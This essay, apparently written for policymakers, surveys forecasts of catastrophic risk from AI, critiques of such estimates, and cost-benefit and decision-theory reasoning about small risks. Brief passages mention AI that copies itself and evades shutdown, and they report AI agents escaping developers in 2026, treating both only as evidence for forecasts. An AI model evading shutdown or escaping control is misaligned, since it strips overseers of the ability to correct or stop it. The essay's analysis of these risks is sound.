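In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Those who did this well received money.

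By October the two groups were still far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the AI experts' median estimates were a 12% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of it causing extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The sceptic's 0.7% is nearly twice the superforecasters' median if it refers to extinction by 2100, but about a third of their median if it refers to a global catastrophe.

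*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of movement in forecasts as puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, which counts against their judgement of other people but doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

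The expert group was unusual in other ways. About 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed for the months of debate may have been more open to the idea of existential catastrophe than those who left.

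The same discussion also covered a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of a percentage. An Institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject and were used to probabilities. Even so, a leader should ask for an estimate in both forms, because an estimate isn't yet reliable if the expert says "1%" but balks at "one in a hundred".

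### What the forecasters had got wrong by 2025

Three years later, the Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
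|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions also had no significant correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-run risk, so the results don't show that the experts are closer to the truth about extinction.

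The AI results are also closer to one surprise than to four, since language models got better at many tasks at once. They give a sceptic good reason to raise the probability of the first claim, that AI becomes powerful enough, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will have harmful aims or whether people will stop it.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual forecast. A leader should therefore prefer a group's median to the view of its most eloquent member, although a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

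### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the participants hadn't engaged properly. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, found through the effective altruism community and the charity funding the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

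A group of sceptics and a group of worried participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their figures attributed the change to the political reaction to the newly released GPT-4 rather than to the other side's arguments.

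Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed about how powerful AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. They disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how soon AI would go far beyond human ability. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

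The two groups were a little closer when asked about other outcomes. The sceptics gave a 1% chance, and the worried group 32%, that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. For extinction or a large fall in population or well-being over the next thousand years, their estimates were 30% and 40%. A sceptic in this study could therefore say "0.1%" and still think there is a fair chance that AI will end badly.

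The participants also estimated how various events before 2030 would change their minds:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics (from 0.1%) | Worried group (from 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.1% | 6% |
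| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |

The sceptics wanted demonstrations, while the worried group gave more weight to theory and to people who work on it. Both groups would change their views a lot if their own peers did. Whether the first event happens was one of the best questions for reducing the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

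Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. So someone with a very low estimate must also think that alarming evidence is unlikely to turn up.

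That makes the first row worth raising with sceptics now. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 did some of what the row describes, although an escape that the developer notices and stops doesn't meet the full test. A sceptic who gave the event in that row a 1% chance in 2023 should be able to explain how the escapes affected that estimate.

These numbers are imprecise because each side had eleven people. When the worried group had ten minutes to consider a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents, its median rose to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the question, its median fell to 17%.

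### Where to start from

Much of the gap between the groups comes from the base rates they use. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Good forecasters usually start from one, then adjust for what is special about the case they are judging, but it is hard to choose which cases are similar.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A simple version of their reasoning uses humanity's own survival for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. A standard rule for events that have never happened adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, which gives a chance of extinction of 1 ÷ 3,002, or about 0.03% per century. But for nearly all of that time nobody had any technology that could threaten the species, so the record mostly reflects natural dangers. The estimate also has the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found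 in the collider argument, since only a species that has survived can look back on its record.

The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. After humans reached most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. This base rate is far higher but no more reliable. Most species did not die out, and people design AI and try to make it useful to them, whereas other species had no influence over how humans developed. One worried participant lowered an estimate during the project after learning more about how often species had gone extinct once humans appeared.

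Neither starting point is obviously wrong, so a forecaster can try both and compare the answers. If one gives 0.03% and the other gives 10%, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of starting point, and the forecaster should say so.

### The 2026 panel

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as a group of 339 chosen experts who make forecasts every month. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, with the same 10% threshold used here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

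| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would escalate to killing a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier incidents to force governments to act.

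To get a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives it a 30% chance and treats all other progress as slow gets 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. The same calculation for 2030 gives about 0.4%. These figures are rough, because progress could fall between the two scenarios and medians don't combine exactly. But someone using them could reasonably tell a minister that a global catastrophe is very unlikely by 2030 and a serious possibility by 2100.

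The panel gave a much higher probability, 62%, to an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered in three rounds. On current trends, they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. These estimates are much higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1%, but in that study a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion, was enough for a catastrophe, while the threshold for the panel's estimates was about 800 million deaths.

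The panel has weaknesses too. Its experts had to estimate the probability of events with no precedent, and a chance as small as 0.08% is very hard to judge. They also answered before the escapes of summer 2026.

A February 2026 survey covered 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk work. Their median estimate was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Few people who think the danger is negligible build a career on it, so the survey is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The question covered permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction by 2100, so the 25% doesn't measure the same thing as the panel's 10%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought that some forms of disempowerment might not even be bad.

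### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can come from only three sources, none of which gives a reliable estimate of this risk.

One way to estimate a probability is from past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by a fifth. There is no such set of past cases for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

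An estimate can also rest on a model of how the event happens. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can use physics and records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones occur and how much dust they would raise. AI risk depends on inventions and governments, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. People might trust it because of a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record can't reveal whether someone overestimates very rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability ten thousand times too high. Yet the mistake affects only the rarest events, so it barely changes the forecaster's score. Under one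 common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so cautious forecasters round up. That penalty could not be applied after extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Among the experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole spread reflects how much different people worry.

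Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that everybody makes forecasts about this, including the people who object to them. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), she points out that calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Numbers also let people see how an opinion changes. In December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The estimate rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on February 11. Over the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", while Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published predictions that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on February 24.

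This is a good case for using numerical estimates for wars. It is a weaker case for using them for extinction, because there have been many invasions and the question was answered within three months.

Hickman's other example is more helpful, partly because its figures are accidentally inconsistent. A sceptic puts extinction risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in a hundred thousand to today's risk, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned" instead of giving numbers.

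A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the risk can't be estimated. They answer such objections by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it concerns who has to justify a policy and doesn't make the danger any smaller.

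They also advise anyone who does use the numbers to trust superforecasters over AI experts. The later check of 38 questions weakens that advice, because the two groups did equally well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against false precision. Nobody can justify choosing 3% over 2%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures has no sound basis. The objection is weaker against using estimates to find out where people disagree, or to show that confidently dismissing the risk requires a probability far below what most forecasters would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where events can prove a forecaster wrong, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

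### How to report the range

A briefing that says "experts put the risk between 0.1% and 25%" is accurate and nearly useless, because it mixes several outcomes. It's better to keep them apart:

| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
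| | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| | Expert panel, 2026 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Chosen sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% |
| | Chosen worried experts, 2023 | 20% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 (no end date) | 5% |
| | Existential-risk summit, 2026 (by 2100) | 25% |

Averaging the whole column would be a mistake because the groups overlap (the 2023 sceptics came from the 2022 tournament) and because Rosenberg and colleagues chose their two groups for their opposing views. The true risk could also lie outside the range of the medians. Each median is only the middle estimate in its group. Individual estimates ranged much further, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

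A fair summary for a minister might read: "In 2026 the median expert on a large panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022 superforecasters put it at about 2%. Individual estimates vary enormously, and nobody has a track record on questions like this." This takes twenty seconds to read aloud and gives the outcome, date, source and main reason for doubt.

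An adviser whose estimate is far outside that range can still be right, but should say which of the four claims accounts for the difference. For example, an adviser might put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 0.01% because they are 99% sure that people would stop the AI in time. The minister can then examine that claim, starting by asking who would stop the AI.

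## Deciding whether a small chance deserves attention

A minister who accepts that AI has a 1% or 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe still needs to know more before deciding whether to spend anything on preventing it. The decision depends on how large the chance is, how much is at stake, and how much of the danger the proposed action would remove. People on both sides tend to skip the last question. Many argue that somebody must act because the chance isn't zero and the loss would be everything, but that reasoning would also justify preparing for an invasion from Mars, since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero.

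### Chappell's minimal argument

Richard Chappell tried in January 2026 to write down the least that someone must believe to take AI safety seriously. Chappell argues roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and nobody should count on politics to stop it. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
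2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose power to it.
4. People shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count as one.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

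This improves on the shortcut because it sets a minimum. But the 1% is the chance of building superintelligence, not the chance of dying from it. Someone who accepts that 1% and gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence is hardly confident, yet would put the chance of extinction at only 0.1%. The conclusion also depends on the precautionary measures working. Chappell leaves open what they should be, because he was writing for people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

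Most of the objections were to the 1% figure. The commenter who put the chance far lower compared today's excitement with that of the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. Another century passed before anyone built ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which some experts expect it soon. He suggested imagining a list of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence, and asking whether the present would be on it. If it would, and the decisive advance is equally likely to come in any of the 100, the chance is already about 1%.

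David Mathers, another commenter, started from a 25% chance within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five to be cautious leaves 0.5%, which he still found worth worrying about. He admitted that 25% might be far too high.

Yarrow Bouchard objected that this reasoning would support taking too many claims seriously. Far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the early arrival of human-level AI, and the stakes there are large too, so by the same reasoning everyone should give Hinduism at least a 1% chance of being true. Mathers answered that supernatural claims conflict with a scientific view of the world, whereas advanced AI breaks no law of nature and several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. That seems right, but it means the 1% has to be based on evidence about AI rather than on the size of the stakes.

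Vasco Grilo put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. He supported some investigation and some precautions, but said that more of either was not urgent. We can check by arithmetic whether that conclusion follows from his estimate.

### A break-even sum

The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of them, and a government programme would cut that risk by a tenth, to 0.9%. The expected number of lives saved is:

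340,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 340,000

American agencies value a "statistical life" at around $10 million, based on what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional one in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such workers receive a total of $10 million and, on average, one dies. At that value, the 340,000 lives are worth $3.4 trillion.

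Now suppose the programme costs $1 billion. It breaks even at the risk where its benefit equals its cost:

$1 billion ÷ (340,000,000 × 0.1 × $10 million) ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million. The same sum for other risks gives:

| Risk that AI kills everyone in the country | Expected lives saved by cutting it a tenth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $340 billion |
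| 3 in a million | about 100 | about $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.4 | $34 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.034 | $340,000 |

Grilo's number therefore justifies a modest research budget and not a billion-dollar programme, which fits what he said. (Defending one in ten million is another matter, since even a small chance that the argument for it is flawed would swamp it.)

The weakest input is the assumption that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth. Agencies base the value of a life on decades of studies, and their figures mostly differ by a factor of two or three. Forecasters at least debate the probability of extinction, but nobody has measured how much $1 billion would change it. If the programme removes only a thousandth of the risk, it breaks even when the risk is 0.03%. If it removes one part in 100,000, the risk has to be about 3%. The commenter who brought up Lovelace thinks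 most AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. If he is right, even a 10% chance of extinction wouldn't justify funding that research. Some of it might increase the danger by making AI more useful and speeding up its development.

It is easy to misread a percentage reduction in a small risk. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its original value, from 1% to 0.999%, the expected number is about 80,000. An official should ask which is meant, and then what the money would buy that could change the outcome.

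### Two larger budgets

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend if it cares only about people already alive. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

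In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend a share x each year, the risk becomes:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and people have ten years to reduce it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones reports that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he drew the inputs at random ten million times, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

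The large percentages are inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. With the baseline inputs, even the first dollar spent would produce less than a dollar of benefit.

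That result comes from Jones's assumption that the money would achieve little. In his baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes a quarter of the risk. In the break-even calculation, $1 billion removes a tenth, which is more than 10,000 times as much per dollar. The first billion probably achieves more than the average billion, because people can start with the cheapest and most promising measures. But there is no good evidence on how much more, and someone can arrive at almost any budget by assuming a risk reduction per dollar between these two figures.

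Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid part of this problem by estimating the cost of a specific list of measures. The list includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect these measures together to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

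Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation, given a population of 330 million and at least a 5 in 9 chance that each person would die if it happened. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion. The package would break even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so the 0.1 figure doesn't have to be exact. That figure is still a judgement, which they defend by asking the reader to picture a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

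Their estimate of the danger comes from Toby Ord, who gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 1.85% per decade. A sceptic who sets the AI figure to zero still gets about 0.8%, and nearly all of the money in the package goes to pandemic measures. Those measures may be worth their cost even without forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

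Some sceptics about AI reach a similar conclusion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that if people fear a virus designed with AI, the virus is the direct hazard. He finds it strange that this fear has produced so little concern about under-investment in epidemiology. A minister who doubts every story about rogue machines can still fund defences against viruses. Those defences do not protect against a loss of control. For that risk, Benthall suggests studying how an AI would get energy and components, and how people could sabotage the supply.

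Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. Counting everyone who might live over millions of years would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and they think no democracy would accept such sacrifices for long.

### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics often say that the argument for AI safety is a trick that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how such a trick works. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic the next day to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day. Pascal can't fault the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

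Nearly everyone thinks Pascal made a mistake, but it is hard to say what it was. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on, multiplying the years by ten each time. Each trade looks good, so the person accepts them all. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

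Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of these unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** It is right to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- **Timidity.** It is sometimes right to turn down a gain of any size to avoid a very slight fall in probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

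Timidity would let Pascal keep his wallet, but it has odd consequences. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new version that saves 10,000, except that in one of every hundred cases where the original would have worked, the new one saves only 999. Each later upgrade multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller, without changing the chance of either. After a thousand upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original, although every upgrade was an obvious improvement.

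The simplest explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit, which also has strange implications. If the universe were already close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could count as trivial, just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts something very close to recklessness. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he argues that the alternatives are worse, partly because they make today's decisions depend on events those decisions don't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this kind of argument,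 and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends its premises against later objections by Russell and others.

Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, and his evidence suggests that people misjudge even chances large enough to matter in practice. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a one in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That chance is far higher than the one in Pascal's mugging, and any insurer would take it seriously.

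### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One old approach is to treat a sufficiently small probability as zero, roughly as people do when they cross the road without thinking about meteorites. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is a problem because anyone can make a probability small by describing the outcome in more detail. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole 50% chance. Similarly, with AI risks, the chance that a particular group releases a particular virus in March 2041 may be less than one in a billion, but a leader who dismisses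 every such scenario separately will ignore their combined risk, however large it is.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, which groups outcomes by how good they are and ignores only the best and worst ends of the range, where the total probability is below the threshold. This solves the splitting problem, but they find it leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Smith's own version doesn't clearly rule out fanaticism either. On the reading Wilkinson says Smith prefers, the threshold in a gamble with finitely many outcomes is always lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, so no outcome is ignored.

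Another, more modest reason to ignore tiny probabilities is that people can't estimate them. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends the practice on roughly this ground. Bostrom's Pascal also has a good instinct at first. When the mugger raises his offer from 100 livres to 20,000, Pascal decides that the mugger is much less likely to pay, and a promise that gets less believable as fast as it gets bigger never becomes a good deal.

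Leaders can decide what to do about a 1% risk without settling any of these disputes. If 1% of airline flights crashed, there would be about a thousand crashes every day. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, whose threshold for ignoring a risk was unusually high, ignored only chances below one in 10,000. The case for responding to a 1% chance of losing 340 million people also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, because the break-even calculation counts only people alive now and values their lives as a transport department would.

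At a risk of one in a billion, however, cutting the danger by a tenth is worth only $340,000, so a $1 billion programme would cost about 3,000 times its benefit. Supporters could justify the programme by counting a trillion lives instead of 340 million, but most of those lives would belong to people who may never exist. The minister would then be in the same position as Pascal, because the answer would depend almost entirely on how many future people the supporters chose to imagine.

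The decision to act on a risk should depend on the chance that acting prevents the disaster, and that chance can be tiny even when the disaster is likely. A programme that lowers a risk from 1% to 0.9% has a one in a thousand chance of preventing the disaster, which is small but ordinary. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint and appeals to the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act affects humanity's whole future. That would be a bad reason to buy the drink even if extinction were quite likely.

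A single researcher or donor falls somewhere in between. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting, which people don't usually call irrational even though one ballot almost never decides the result. Seat belts are another common comparison, because a belt is very unlikely to matter on any one trip. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. Wearing a belt takes almost no effort, and it reduces a lifetime risk that isn't tiny.

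### Thresholds that institutions already use

Astronomers have agreed in advance how to respond to small chances of an asteroid impact. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories, then notified governments, as it does for any object larger than ten metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. A sister group of space agencies starts considering missions at the same probability if the object is over 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Preparations on the ground start only when the chance passes 10% and the impact is less than 20 years away.

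The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on February 18, 2025, and fell below 0.01% within a week. Nobody had made a mistake; the estimate changed because each new observation narrowed the band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. While the Earth was still inside the narrowing band, it took up a growing share of the band, so the chance rose. When further observations showed that the Earth was outside the band, the chance dropped sharply.

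A 1% threshold doesn't suit every danger. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 could wreck a city, and at 1% astronomers only told governments and pointed more telescopes at it, which cost very little. They take more demanding steps against larger objects. 2024 YR4 reached 3 on the Torino scale, which rates asteroid threats from 0 to 10. A level 6 object poses a serious but still uncertain threat of global catastrophe, and the scale advises that governments may need contingency plans if it could arrive within three decades. AI risk has no equivalent of the telescopes, so a few weeks of observation won't move an estimate of it from 3% to nearly zero.

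Nuclear regulators set numerical goals for a danger they can't rule out. In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' risk of immediate death from all other accidents. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal was 5 in 10 million. Engineers also work to a limit of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. The limit for a large early release of radioactive material is stricter, at one in 100,000 a year, because a release would hurt far more people.

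Spread evenly over the years, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 gives each person a risk of about one in 7,400 a year. This is about 270 times the goal for people living near a reactor, which is 5 in 10 million a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would exceed that goal about a hundredfold. One in 7,400 is also close to an American's annual chance of dying on the roads, which most people put up with, but 41,000 road deaths a year don't end the country. Critics of nuclear regulation also think its standards are too strict. Even so, a government that holds reactors to this goal would have trouble explaining why one in 7,400 is too small to look into.

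A numerical goal doesn't guarantee safety. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American limit, although most of those reactors were never subject to it.

### Whether the subject distracts from present harms

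A leader can accept that a risk is large enough to matter and still think talking about it does more harm than good. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and trace it to several critics. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. David Thorstad wrote in 2024 that companies use talk of extinction to look responsible while deflecting attention from the harm they already do.

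Swoboda and colleagues put the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

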